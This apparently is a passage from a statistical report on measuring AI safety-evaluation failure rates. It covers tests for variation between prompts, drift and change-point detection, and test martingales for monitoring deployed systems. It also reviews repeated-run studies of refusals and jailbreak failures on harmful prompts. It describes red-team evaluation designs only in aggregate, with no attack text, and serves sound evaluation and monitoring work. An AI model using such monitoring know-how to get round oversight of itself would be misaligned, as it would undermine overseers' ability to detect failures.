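The tester must also choose the groups without looking at the outcomes. If the tester sorts prompts into "seems dangerous" and "seems safe" after seeing which ones failed, the groups will differ even if every prompt has the same probability of failure. If the tester finishes all 50 attempts at one prompt before starting the next, and the system changes during the test, the change will look like a difference between prompts. Running the attempts in random order across prompts prevents this.

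A low p-value does not show why the groups differ. The prompts may have different failure probabilities, or one failure may make the next more likely, for example because the system keeps a memory of earlier conversations. The judge may also be less reliable on some prompts than on others.

### Tarone's test and the beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model gives overdispersion a specific form. Each prompt has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The average probability is π = α/(α + β). *A note on goodness of fit testing for the Poisson distribution* (2025) gives the variance of the number of failures in n attempts as

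nπ(1 − π)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

When ρ is zero, all prompts have the same probability and the variance is binomial. A larger ρ means larger differences between prompts.

Tarone (1979), in *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution*, derived a test that is the most sensitive available for small departures of this kind when there are many groups. O'Neill, in *Tarone's Z Test*, implements it in the programming language R. The statistic is

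Z = [Σ(xᵢ − nᵢp̂)²/(p̂(1 − p̂)) − Σnᵢ] / √(2Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1)).

In the example, the squared deviations add up to 180. Dividing by 0.09 gives 2,000, and subtracting the 1,000 attempts leaves 1,000. The denominator is √98,000, or about 313, so Z is about 3.19. If every group shares one probability, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and a value at least this high has a probability of about 0.0007. O'Neill's code doubles this figure to allow for departures in either direction. A tester looking only for overdispersion can use the undoubled figure.

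When groups are equal in size, Z is a rescaled version of X² and adds no information. Its p-value is smaller because it uses a symmetrical bell curve instead of the chi-square distribution, which has a long right tail. With only 20 groups, this exaggerates the evidence, so 0.003 is the more trustworthy figure. The two tests differ in substance when group sizes are unequal, because Tarone's gives more weight to prompts with more attempts.

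Tarone's test does not require the probabilities to follow a beta distribution. It is a C(α) test, and *Neyman's C(α) Test for Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2013) shows that, in the similar case of Poisson counts, the statistic is the same for any distribution of the hidden differences that meets some conditions on its moments.

Another approach is to fit the binomial and beta-binomial models to the same data and compare their likelihoods, which are the probabilities that the fitted models assign to the observed counts. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

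LR = 2(log L₁ − log L₀),

where L₁ is the highest likelihood under the beta-binomial model and L₀ the highest under the binomial. In the example, the best-fitting ρ is about 0.024 and LR is about 7.2.

The usual way to turn LR into a p-value fails here because it assumes that the hypothesised value of a parameter lies inside its possible range, so that estimates can fall on either side of it. The hypothesised value here, ρ = 0, is on the boundary because the model does not allow ρ to be negative. When many groups share one probability, their counts will vary less than the binomial model predicts on average about half the time. The best estimate of ρ is then zero, the two models coincide and LR is zero. LR should therefore be compared with an equal mixture of zero and a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

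This halves the p-value for any positive LR, from about 0.007 to 0.004 in the example, and lowers the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 2.71. A tester who ignores the boundary will miss some real differences. *Generalized score test of homogeneity for mixed effects models* found in simulations of related tests that accounting for such constraints can substantially increase the chance of detecting variation.

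| Test of the 20 prompts | Statistic | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 40 on 19 degrees of freedom | 0.003 |
| Tarone, one-sided | 3.19 | 0.0007 |
| Beta-binomial likelihood ratio | 7.2 | 0.004 |

All three tests reject a single failure probability, but a test may fail to reject one because it has too little data. *Quantifying the HIV reservoir with dilution assays and deep viral sequencing* (2023) simulated a likelihood-ratio test for overdispersion in laboratory assays and found that its power, the chance of detecting real overdispersion, was very low in every case. Even with overdispersion present, the paper's more flexible model estimated the main quantity less accurately than the simple one because its estimates varied so much.

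A good fit does not establish the shape of the distribution either. Garren, Smith and colleagues, in *On a likelihood-based goodness-of-fit test of the beta-binomial model*, found that a test of fit proposed by Brooks and co-authors in 1997 could not distinguish the beta-binomial from some very different models. The data in the example could likewise come from just two kinds of prompt, with failure rates of 4% and 16%, rather than from a smooth range of rates. The evidence that the prompts differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular distribution of failure rates, including the beta distributions that researchers have fitted to jailbreak results.

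### Exact and simulated tests for small counts

All these p-values are approximations, and they can be badly wrong when failures are few. Suppose a tester runs each of ten prompts ten times and sees three failures, all on the same prompt, so the expected number of failures per prompt is 0.3. The chi-square statistic is about 27.8 on 9 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.001. Tarone's Z is about 4.2, with a p-value near 0.00001.

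The exact p-value is about 0.0074, seven times the chi-square figure and more than 500 times Tarone's. If the prompts are interchangeable, the three failures are equally likely to fall on any three of the 100 attempts. The prompt with the first failure has 9 of the 99 remaining attempts, so the second failure falls on the same prompt with probability 9/99. The third then does so with probability 8/98, and the p-value is the product of the two. This is still fairly strong evidence against a shared probability, but far weaker than under the approximations. With only two failures, the smallest possible p-value would be 9/99, or about 9%, so no result could reach the usual 5% threshold.

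For larger tests, a computer can do the same thing by shuffling. In the 20-prompt example, it would scatter the 100 failures at random among the 1,000 attempts, recalculate X², and repeat this at least 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an X² of at least 40, counting the real data as one of the shuffles. The method needs no minimum count, and it needs no estimate of the shared failure probability because the total number of failures stays fixed.

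The other option is to simulate data from a binomial model. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) did this for the number of girls in more than 35,000 families from Saxony, each with eight children. The variance of the counts was 1.081 times the binomial variance. In 10,000 data sets simulated with a constant probability, 98% of the ratios lay between 0.984 and 1.016, so chance is unlikely to explain even this small excess. With 750 families, the same ratio would only just have reached a p-value of 0.05. A variance ratio therefore means little unless the tester knows how much it would vary by chance, and a small excess can be highly significant without mattering much in practice.

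### The correlation between attempts and the corrected margin of error

If a test finds that failure rates differ between prompts, the tester needs to correct the standard error of the overall failure rate. The correction depends on the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same prompt.

Let P be the failure probability of a randomly chosen prompt, with mean π and variance τ². Given P, the attempts at that prompt are independent. The probability that two particular attempts both fail is then the average of P², which equals π² + τ². Subtracting π², the value for unrelated attempts, leaves a covariance of τ². A single attempt has variance π(1 − π), so the correlation between the two attempts is

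ρ = τ²/[π(1 − π)].

This is the same ρ as in the beta-binomial model, but the derivation does not assume a beta distribution.

The number of failures in n attempts at one prompt has n variance terms of π(1 − π) and n(n − 1) covariance terms of τ². Added together, they give

nπ(1 − π)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Survey researchers call the factor in square brackets the design effect. They face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. This factor is also the variance ratio that Lexis's method estimates, and it has the same form as Bortkiewicz's formula.

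In the example, setting 1 + 49ρ equal to 2.105 gives ρ of about 0.023. Two attempts at the same prompt are only slightly correlated, but with 50 attempts per prompt this more than doubles the variance. The usual binomial standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about 0.0095. Multiplying it by √2.105 gives about 0.014, which widens the 95% interval from 8.1–11.9% to 7.3–12.7%. The 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 475 attempts at 475 different prompts.

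Lecture notes from Purdue University recommend the same correction for regression models, where the analyst divides X² by its degrees of freedom and multiplies every standard error by the square root of the result. When the groups are equal in size, the tester can also find the standard error without a model by dividing the standard deviation of the 20 prompt rates, about 0.062, by √20, which again gives 0.014. A careful tester would make the interval a little wider still, because 20 rates give only a rough estimate of their spread.

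As n grows, the standard error approaches τ/√m, which is about 0.010 in the example, and more attempts at the same prompts cannot reduce it below that. Chuprov warned of this problem in a lecture on the stability of statistics. He showed that if every pair of observations has the same positive covariance, the expected squared error of their mean can never fall below that covariance, however many observations there are. In the prompt test, only attempts at the same prompt are correlated, so adding new prompts does reduce the error.

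The corrected standard error applies to the wider population of prompts only if the 20 prompts are a random sample from it.

### One attempt per prompt

None of these methods can detect differences between prompts if the tester draws a new prompt for every attempt. Each attempt then fails with probability π, the average of the failure probability P over the random choice of prompt. Because the tester draws each prompt independently, the probability of any sequence of outcomes is a product with one factor for each attempt, π for a failure and 1 − π for anything else. This product is the same as under a constant failure probability π and does not depend on the variance τ².

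If each new prompt is attempted only once, a population of prompts that all fail 10% of the time produces data with exactly the same distribution as one in which a tenth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. Grouping the attempts into daily batches doesn't help distinguish the two populations, since the number of failures in each batch is binomial in both cases. Grouping by prompt doesn't help either. When every group contains a single attempt, X² equals the number of attempts whatever the outcomes, and Tarone's formula becomes zero divided by zero.

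Lexis's birth statistics had nearly the same structure. Apart from twins, a family contributes at most one birth to a month's figures, so monthly totals cannot be used to tell whether some parents are more likely than others to have girls. The Saxon study grouped children by family and found excess dispersion, corresponding to a correlation of about 0.012 between siblings' sexes. Lexis's data could therefore fit the urn model even if families differed, and he acknowledged that his result did not require the sex ratio to be the same for all women.

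The binomial interval for the average failure rate is still valid under this design.

### Rerunning a fixed benchmark

Benchmarks usually have the opposite design. The evaluator keeps a fixed list of prompts and runs the whole list again for each new test. If prompt j fails with probability pⱼ and the attempts are independent, the total number of failures in one run of m prompts has variance

Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = mp̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pⱼ − p̄)²,

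where p̄ is the average of the pⱼ. To derive the right-hand side, write the left as Σpⱼ − Σpⱼ² and replace Σpⱼ² with mp̄² + Σ(pⱼ − p̄)². The first term on the right is the binomial variance. The second is a sum of squares, so unequal prompts always make the total vary less than a binomial count would. This is the Poisson scheme, and it produces subnormal dispersion.

The effect can be large. If ten prompts in a 100-prompt benchmark fail 90% of the time and the other 90 fail about 1.1% of the time, the average is ten failures per run. If every prompt had a 10% chance of failing, the variance would be 9 and the standard deviation 3. The actual variance is about 1.9 and the standard deviation about 1.4. A developer who sees 10, 9, 11, 10 and 10 failures in five monthly runs might conclude that the system has a dependable 10% failure rate, even though no prompt fails close to 10% of the time.

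If the developer groups the attempts from the same five runs by prompt, with five outcomes per prompt, the variance between groups averages about four times the binomial value, compared with about 0.2 times when they are grouped by run. This is an example of Markov's regrouping objection. The developer can make the comparison only by keeping the result for each prompt, which a published total does not include.

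Drift can hide the shortfall in variance. Suppose the system also changes from month to month, so that the expected number of failures per run varies with a standard deviation of about 2.7. This adds about 7 to the variance of the run totals, bringing it to roughly 9, the value for a constant 10% chance of failure. The run totals would then show normal dispersion, even though the failure probability differs across both prompts and months.

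## Tests of order, drift and sudden change

Dispersion tests use only the number of failures in each group, so they can miss drift that shows in the order of the outcomes. Tests of order can detect this drift because, if the outcomes are exchangeable, every arrangement of a given number of failures is equally likely. An arrangement that random shuffling would rarely produce is evidence that the failure probability changed or that one outcome affected the next.

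### Runs of failures

A run is an unbroken series of identical outcomes, so the sequence 00110 has three runs. In 1940 Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz based a test on the number of runs.

Suppose 20 of 200 attempts fail. With n₁ failures and n₀ other outcomes among N attempts, two neighbouring attempts differ with probability 2n₁n₀/[N(N − 1)]. There are N − 1 neighbouring pairs and every change of outcome starts a new run, so the expected number of runs is

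1 + 2n₁n₀/N = 1 + 36 = 37.

The standard deviation is √{2n₁n₀(2n₁n₀ − N)/[N²(N − 1)]}, or about 2.5. A log with 27 runs is four standard deviations below the expected number, so the failures are clustered. The probability of so few runs is about 0.00004 under a normal approximation. An exact count of the arrangements gives a higher figure, about 0.0008, because 20 failures can produce at most 41 runs and the distribution has a long tail on the low side. A server fault that lasted for several attempts could cause such clustering, and so could a tester who repeated a prompt that had just worked.

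The runs test is poor at detecting drift. If 5 of the first 100 attempts fail and 15 of the next 100, the failure rate has tripled, but the expected number of runs is about 36, compared with 37 if the rate had stayed constant. The test can also miss perfect regularity. A system that fails on every tenth attempt produces 40 runs in 200 attempts, and about 12% of random arrangements of the same 20 failures have at least that many.

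### Autocorrelation and cycles

Autocorrelation extends the comparison beyond neighbours. If xₜ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the autocorrelation at lag k is

rₖ = Σ(xₜ − p̂)(xₜ₊ₖ − p̂) / Σ(xₜ − p̂)²,

where the upper sum runs over all pairs of attempts that are k apart. When the attempts are i.i.d., rₖ usually lies within 2/√N of zero, or 0.14 for 200 attempts. At lag 1 it carries nearly the same information as the runs test, and a typical log with 27 runs has r₁ of about 0.28. The system that fails on every tenth attempt has r₁ of only −0.11, but its r₁₀ is 0.95.

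A correlation test can miss a pattern if it checks the wrong lag. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats two zeros followed by two ones. Its correlation at lag 1 is zero, although the pattern is completely predictable and the correlation at lag 2 is −1. Checking 20 lags separately would produce about one false alarm at the 5% level, so statisticians often combine the squared correlations into a single statistic, as in the Ljung–Box test. Because lags count attempts rather than hours, uneven spacing between attempts can also blur a daily cycle.

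A weak cycle may be undetectable at every single lag. Suppose a tester makes one attempt an hour for four weeks, 672 in all, and the failure probability swings smoothly between 5% and 15% each day. The correlation at lag 1 is about 0.013, a third of its standard error. A spectral test instead asks how closely the whole series follows a wave of a given frequency f, using the periodogram

I(f) = |Σ(xₜ − p̂)e^(−2πift)|² / N.

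At the daily frequency, I(f) would average nearly six times its usual level. If attempts were i.i.d., I(f) would exceed three times that level only 5% of the time at any one frequency, so a tester who had planned to check for a daily cycle would probably find it. A tester who searched all 335 or so frequencies would need a peak almost nine times the usual level, and would usually miss the daily cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff's evenly spaced GPT-4o runs suit this kind of analysis.

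A spectral test cannot find a cycle longer than the record, or a daily cycle if the tester always runs the system at the same hour. It also detects a single jump poorly, because the jump's effect spreads over many low frequencies instead of forming one clear peak.

### Control charts and CUSUM

For continuing production, the engineer Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in the 1920s. The tester fixes a baseline failure rate p₀, plots the rate in each batch of n attempts and raises an alarm when it falls outside

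p₀ ± 3√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n].

With a baseline of 10% and 200 attempts a day, the limits are 3.6% and 16.4%. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs on roughly one day in 300. If the failure rate jumps to 20%, the chart has about a 91% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. A lasting rise to 12% is much harder to detect, because each day's batch has only about a 4% chance of crossing the limit and the chart doesn't use earlier days' results. The alarm would take about four weeks on average.

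CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small pieces of evidence. The tester chooses a raised rate p₁ to look for and updates a score after every attempt:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + wₜ).

The weight wₜ is ln(p₁/p₀) after a failure and ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] after a success. For a rise from 10% to 12%, each failure adds 0.182 to the score and each success subtracts 0.022. The score tends to fall at the old rate and climb at the new one, and resetting it to zero stops a long quiet period from delaying the alarm. Under a standard approximation, an alarm level of 4.6 leads to a false alarm about every eight months and detection of the rise after about nine days. The control chart takes three times as long to detect the rise, with a similar rate of false alarms.

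A CUSUM tuned to one size of change can be slow to detect another. If the tester sets p₁ at 20%, the score tends to climb only when the true rate is above about 14.5%, so a rise to 12% could go unnoticed for a long time. A short burst of failures may also end before the score reaches the alarm level. To detect a fall in the rate, the tester needs a second score.

Both methods need an accurate baseline. If the rate was 12% all along, a tester who assumed 10% will eventually get a false alarm. The chart's limits also assume binomial variation between batches. When every batch reruns the same fixed benchmark, the totals can vary far less, which makes the limits too wide unless the tester calculates them from the variation in earlier runs.

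### Searching for a change point

A change-point test searches a finished log for the point where the failure rate shifted. For every possible split, it divides the likelihood of the outcomes under separate failure rates before and after the split by their likelihood under a single rate. The test statistic is the largest of these ratios.

In the log with 5 failures in the first 100 attempts and 15 in the last 100, the likelihood-ratio statistic for a split in the middle is about 5.8. If the tester knew in advance that the developer had updated the system at that point, the 5% threshold would be 3.84 and the change would be significant. If the tester had to search for the date, the threshold would be higher, because checking many dates makes a large statistic more likely to arise by chance. Even if the search left out the first and last 15% of the log, the threshold would be nearly 9, and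 the same data would no longer be enough. A dated record of system updates therefore makes the test more powerful without raising its false-positive rate.

The usual version of the test assumes one permanent jump. It often detects a gradual drift too, but gives it a misleading date, and it can miss a rise that later reverses. Changes near either end of the log are hard to find because one side of the split has few attempts. Ramdas and colleagues point out that no test can be certain of detecting a single change, however long the log continues afterwards, because the number of attempts before the change is limited.

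### Looking more than once

The 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary test applies to one analysis of a sample whose size the tester fixed in advance. Szabadváry (2026) notes in *Betting on Moments* that such tests raise too many false alarms when testers apply them repeatedly. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% with two equally spaced looks at the accumulating data, 14% with five, and 19% with ten.

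The looks share data, so the risk grows more slowly than it would with separate experiments. It still approaches certainty as the looks continue without end, because the gap between the observed and expected rates, measured in standard errors, will at some point wander past any fixed threshold. A tester who checks a dashboard every morning and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 can therefore find a "change" in a perfectly stable system. (Stopping when a jailbreak first succeeds causes a separate problem, because it affects the failure rate itself.)

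If the tester plans the number of looks in advance, a stricter threshold at each look can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For ten equally spaced looks, that threshold is a p-value of about 0.01. Monitoring a deployed system has no planned last look, so statisticians have returned to the idea of Ville's gambler.

### A gambler's capital as a test

A test martingale is the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 unit, never goes into debt and bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The expected capital after the next bet then equals the present capital. Ville's inequality states that, for any c greater than 1,

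P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching c. The game is fair, so the expected final capital cannot exceed the starting capital of 1. A gambler who reaches c ends with at least c, and one who doesn't ends with at least zero, so the probability of reaching c is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however often the tester checks.

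Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, construct a simple game for sequences of zeros and ones:

1. The tester divides the log into pairs of attempts. The gambler does not bet on the first pair.
2. For each later pair, the gambler learns how many of the two attempts failed but not their order. If both failed or neither did, there is no bet.
3. If exactly one failed, the gambler assigns probability q to the order 01 and 1 − q to 10, using only earlier outcomes.
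4. The tester reveals the order and multiplies the gambler's capital by twice the probability assigned to it.

If the outcomes are exchangeable, the two orders are equally likely whatever the failure rate. The expected multiplier is ½ × 2q + ½ × 2(1 − q) = 1, so the game is fair. A poor choice of q costs the gambler money but does not weaken the guarantee.

Suppose the gambler believes that failures cluster, with a 35% chance of failure right after a failure and 7% otherwise. After a failure, the gambler gives the order 10 a probability of 0.35/(0.35 + 0.07), or about 0.83. After any other outcome, the gambler gives the order 01 a probability of 0.93/(0.93 + 0.65), or about 0.59. The table shows the gambler's progress through the sequence 01 10 00 01 10 10.

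| Pair | Outcome just before | Probability given to this order | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | None | No bet | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Failure | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 00 | No failure | No bet | 1 | 1.67 |
| 01 | No failure | 0.59 | 1.18 | 1.96 |
| 10 | Failure | 0.83 | 1.67 | 3.27 |
| 10 | No failure | 0.41 | 0.82 | 2.69 |

In practice the gambler estimates the two chances from the earlier part of the log. Saha and Ramdas prove that the capital then grows exponentially if each outcome depends on the one before it in this way. But growth can be slow. Even a gambler who knew the chances were 35% and 7% would need roughly 1,150 attempts to reach 100 units. The runs test gave strong evidence of similar clustering from the 200 attempts in the log with 27 runs.

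### Why betting on single attempts fails

Betting on each attempt as it comes cannot test exchangeability. Suppose a bet multiplies the capital by a after a failure and by b otherwise. If the failure probability is p, the expected multiplier is pa + (1 − p)b. Exchangeability does not specify p, so the expected multiplier must be at most 1 for every p between 0 and 1. Values of p near 1 force a to be at most 1, and values near 0 force b to be at most 1, so the capital can never grow.

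Ramdas and colleagues prove the general result for nonnegative supermartingales, which represent capital that never becomes negative and is never expected to increase. If a process based on the full sequence of outcomes has this property under every exchangeable distribution, it can never rise, so it has no power against any departure from exchangeability. The proof relies on the fact that switching to a new constant probability after each attempt can imitate any sequence, so a game that is not favourable under any constant probability is not favourable for any other sequence either.

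Betting on pairs avoids this result because the tester doesn't see some of the information until after the bet. The two possible orders are then equally likely, whatever the unknown p is. However, the tester may stop only after a complete pair.

Ramdas and colleagues keep the full data and run a separate game for every possible value of p. Each game starts with 1 unit of capital, and the tester counts only the smallest capital among the games. If the true failure probability is p*, the game for p* is fair, and the smallest capital never exceeds the capital in that game. The smallest capital is therefore an e-process, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops. It need not be a supermartingale, but if the failure probability is constant, the chance that it ever reaches 100 and triggers a false alarm is still at most 1%.

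Their e-process is a ratio. The numerator is the likelihood of the outcomes averaged over Markov models, in which the chance of failure depends on the previous outcome. The denominator is the highest likelihood that any constant failure probability gives. Averaging over so many models lowers the ratio by a factor roughly equal to the number of attempts, so the ratio falls at first even if failures cluster. For clustering as strong as in the worked example, it then grows nearly seven times as fast per attempt as the capital from betting on pairs. It too misses some patterns, and it shrinks towards zero on the sequence that alternates between two zeros and two ones.

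The e-process can detect some changes it was not designed for. In one simulation, the failure probability was 0.1 for 5,000 attempts and 0.4 for the next 5,000. The attempts were independent, but over the whole log a failure followed another failure about 34% of the time and any other outcome about 22% of the time. The e-process rose above 10²⁰. If the new rate had continued indefinitely, the e-process would have fallen back towards zero as attempts at the old rate became a smaller share of the log. A tester who set an alarm threshold in advance would detect the change, but one who first looked much later might not. Ramdas and colleagues describe an adjustment that retains evidence from the earlier peak but reduces its value, in this example to about 10¹⁷.

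### Conformal martingales

In Vladimir Vovk's conformal martingales, the tester also withholds information from the gambler. After n attempts with k failures, the tester draws a random number pₙ, uniformly between 0 and k/n if attempt n failed and between k/n and 1 otherwise. If the outcomes are exchangeable, these numbers are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The gambler sees only the numbers and bets that they don't follow this pattern. A valid bet is any nonnegative function f on the interval from 0 to 1 whose average is 1, and it multiplies the gambler's capital by f(pₙ).

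In the simulation, the failure rate jumps to 40% after a long period at 10%. Just after the jump, the numbers fall below 0.1 in 40% of cases instead of 10%. A gambler who knew both rates would choose a bet that multiplied the capital by 4 when a number fell below 0.1 and by 2/3 otherwise, and would reach 100 units after about 15 attempts. A real tester doesn't know the rates or the date of the jump, so Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, divided the capital among thousands of possible bets and kept a reserve that moved into them gradually. The final capital was about 10¹⁹⁵, compared with about 10²⁵⁹ for a benchmark that used the true rates and date. Both would have passed an alarm threshold of 100 long before the end, so the difference matters more for small changes.

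For other kinds of data, the tester scores how unusual each observation is and ranks the scores. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2020) did this with 9,298 images of handwritten digits. The capital grew to 4.7 × 10¹⁸ with the images in their original order, but shrank to 0.014 after a random shuffle.

A test martingale needs a betting strategy suited to the kind of change it is meant to detect. In *Conformal testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2021), a general-purpose strategy called the Simple Jumper performed poorly on data in which each outcome depended on the previous one. A martingale designed for that dependence came close to the best benchmarks.

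A practical weakness is that a gambler who loses most of the capital during a stable period must win it back after a change before an alarm is possible. CUSUM avoids this by comparing the present capital with its lowest earlier value, and the related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the gains since every earlier moment. Both give a weaker guarantee against false alarms. With a threshold of 100, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 100 attempts, whereas under Ville's inequality the chance of ever having one is at most 1%. At 200 attempts a day, guaranteeing an average of 300 days between false alarms would require a threshold of 60,000.

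*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) compared the procedures on data that switched from white wines to red. With one set of scores, the median delay before the alarm was 70 wines for the plain threshold, 68 for CUSUM and 64 for Shiryaev–Roberts. Across different scores, the median delay for the plain threshold ranged from 29 to 720 wines, so the choice of score mattered far more than the choice of procedure.

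### Faster bets and lower thresholds

In work published in 2026, Szabadváry tried to shorten these delays. The Simple Jumper mainly detects changes in the average of the random numbers, so he added bets on other features of their distribution, such as its spread, using a family of curves called Legendre polynomials. On the wine data, the median delay fell from 86 observations to 83 at a threshold of 100, from 125 to 112 at 10,000 and from 165 to 141 at a million. The improvement was small at 100, the threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate, and the data were quality scores, not yes-or-no verdicts. Another version spreads the capital over five betting speeds, one of which never gains or loses, so the total never falls below one fifth of its starting value. This limits losses during stable periods.

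Lowering the alarm threshold can also help detect a change sooner. Ville's inequality guarantees that a martingale reaches 100 at most 1% of the time when nothing has changed, but many reach it less often, so a lower threshold can still keep the error rate within 1%. In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulate many stable streams, record the highest capital in each and set the threshold from those peaks. With 999 simulated streams and a 1% error rate, the threshold is the 990th peak in ascending order. Simulation is easy for a conformal martingale because the numbers in a stable stream are uniform random numbers.

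The lower threshold is valid only for the period the simulations covered. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a conformal test calibrated for 200 observations exceeded its intended false-alarm rate when monitoring continued past that point.

Ding and colleagues also derive limits on the chance of missing a change. Saha and Ramdas had listed the lack of such limits as a gap in the theory of conformal martingales. The analysis by Ding and colleagues shows why restarting helps. If the rate changes after 5,000 attempts, then 100 attempts later a scheme that learns its bets from the whole history is using 5,100 attempts, of which only 100 are relevant. A scheme that spreads its capital over many possible restart dates can learn from the recent attempts alone, and the penalty for spreading the capital grows only with the logarithm of the number of dates.

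All these guarantees assume that the scores are exchangeable when nothing has gone wrong. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions this assumption for systems that keep learning during use and produce the scores used to monitor them.

### When a log passes

A log can pass every test of order even though its prompts differ greatly. In the earlier example, two of 100 prompts failed on all ten attempts and the others never failed. If the tester runs those 1,000 attempts in random order, the outcomes are exchangeable, so any valid test of order will raise an alarm no more often than its stated false-alarm rate, however large the difference between prompts. Grouping the same outcomes by prompt would reveal the difference. A change in the system can still be detected under random ordering because it affects all later attempts, so a tester who records both the prompt and the time can check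 for both problems.

Passing a test is also weak evidence of stability if the test was unlikely to detect a change. If the failure probability rises from 8% in the first 100 attempts to 12% in the next 100, comparing the two halves at the 5% significance level detects the rise only about one time in six. Showing that the rate changed by less than a given margin requires a different test, whose null hypothesis is that the rate changed by at least that much.

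A larger sample lets the tests detect smaller changes in the failure rate, but no finite log can establish a limiting frequency, because the rate may start to drift or swing after the log ends.

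## Repeated-run experiments: how much failure rates differ between prompts

Running the same prompt repeatedly can separate chance variation on that prompt from differences between prompts, but noise in the judge's verdicts can look like either one. Isolating that noise requires the judge to score the same response more than once. Few published experiments repeat both the runs and the verdicts, so their conclusions depend on which sources of variation they could detect.

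### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first appeared December 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 responses in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A prompt counted as "flipped" if its verdicts were not all the same.

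| Model | Flipped in 5 runs at temperature 0 | Flipped in 5 runs at temperature 1 | Flipped in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

A flip rate rises with the number of runs, and it counts a prompt with one verdict that differs from the rest the same as a prompt whose verdicts split evenly. It therefore doesn't measure the chance that a given verdict will change.

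The flips show that verdicts on the same prompt vary by chance, but the data are also strong evidence that refusal rates differ between prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.3% of the time. If every prompt had the same 20.7% chance of some other verdict, about 99% of prompts would have flipped at least once in 20 runs, but only 27.3% did. Most prompts must therefore have had a chance of refusal close to 0 or 1, with a minority in between. Requests for copyrighted text made up much of that minority. On 89% of these 112 prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable.

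The judge caused some of the flips. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the prompts, but the judge's verdicts differed on 9 of them, which accounts for at least 9 of the model's 81 flips at that temperature. For Llama, the verdicts differed on only 1 of 643 such prompts. The judge ran at temperature 1, which probably contributed. The three-way scale also added flips. The average flip rate over 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted it as compliance.

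For Llama 3.1 8B alone, with a larger Llama model as judge, Larsen also compared single runs with the majority verdict of all 20 and found that they agreed 92.5% of the time. When single runs were compared with the majority of the five runs at one temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that a test with one run per prompt misclassifies about 7.5% of prompts. This is a problem for anyone who wants a list of unsafe prompts, but one run per prompt still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate. The majority verdict does not, because it would count a prompt that fails in 7 of 20 runs as safe.

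### A hundred runs per prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* adapts a method from electronics, where engineers vary heat or voltage to make hidden faults appear sooner. It stresses language models by repeating prompts and raising the sampling temperature. Four models answered 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0 and fewer times at higher temperatures. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

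Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had scored almost the same on a conventional test with three runs per prompt, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Over 100 runs their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. The size of the gap depends heavily on the definition of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
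| Either of these or an incoherent response | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Running the same prompts more times at the same temperature raises the share of prompts with at least one failure, but it does not change the expected average failure rate. The paper's scoring rules give half credit to a response that neither clearly refuses nor provides harmful content. By those rules, the 100-run results correspond to scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. The paper presents the gap between its results and the conventional scores as something that repetition revealed, but something besides the number of runs, perhaps a difference in scoring, must explain much of it.

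Each model's estimated failure rate is also less precise than 9,000 responses would suggest, because the responses come from only 90 prompts. For Gemma, the binomial standard error is 0.4 percentage points, but it would be 4.2 points if each prompt always produced the same verdict.

A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), suggests that the second figure is more accurate at temperature 0. It describes the same design, but with about 225 prompts instead of 90. In its three-run test, the least safe model failed on 31.9% of attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of failure, 32% of prompts would have produced no failures in three runs, compared with 68% if each prompt either always failed or never did. The actual share was roughly two thirds, so nearly all of the variation was between prompts.

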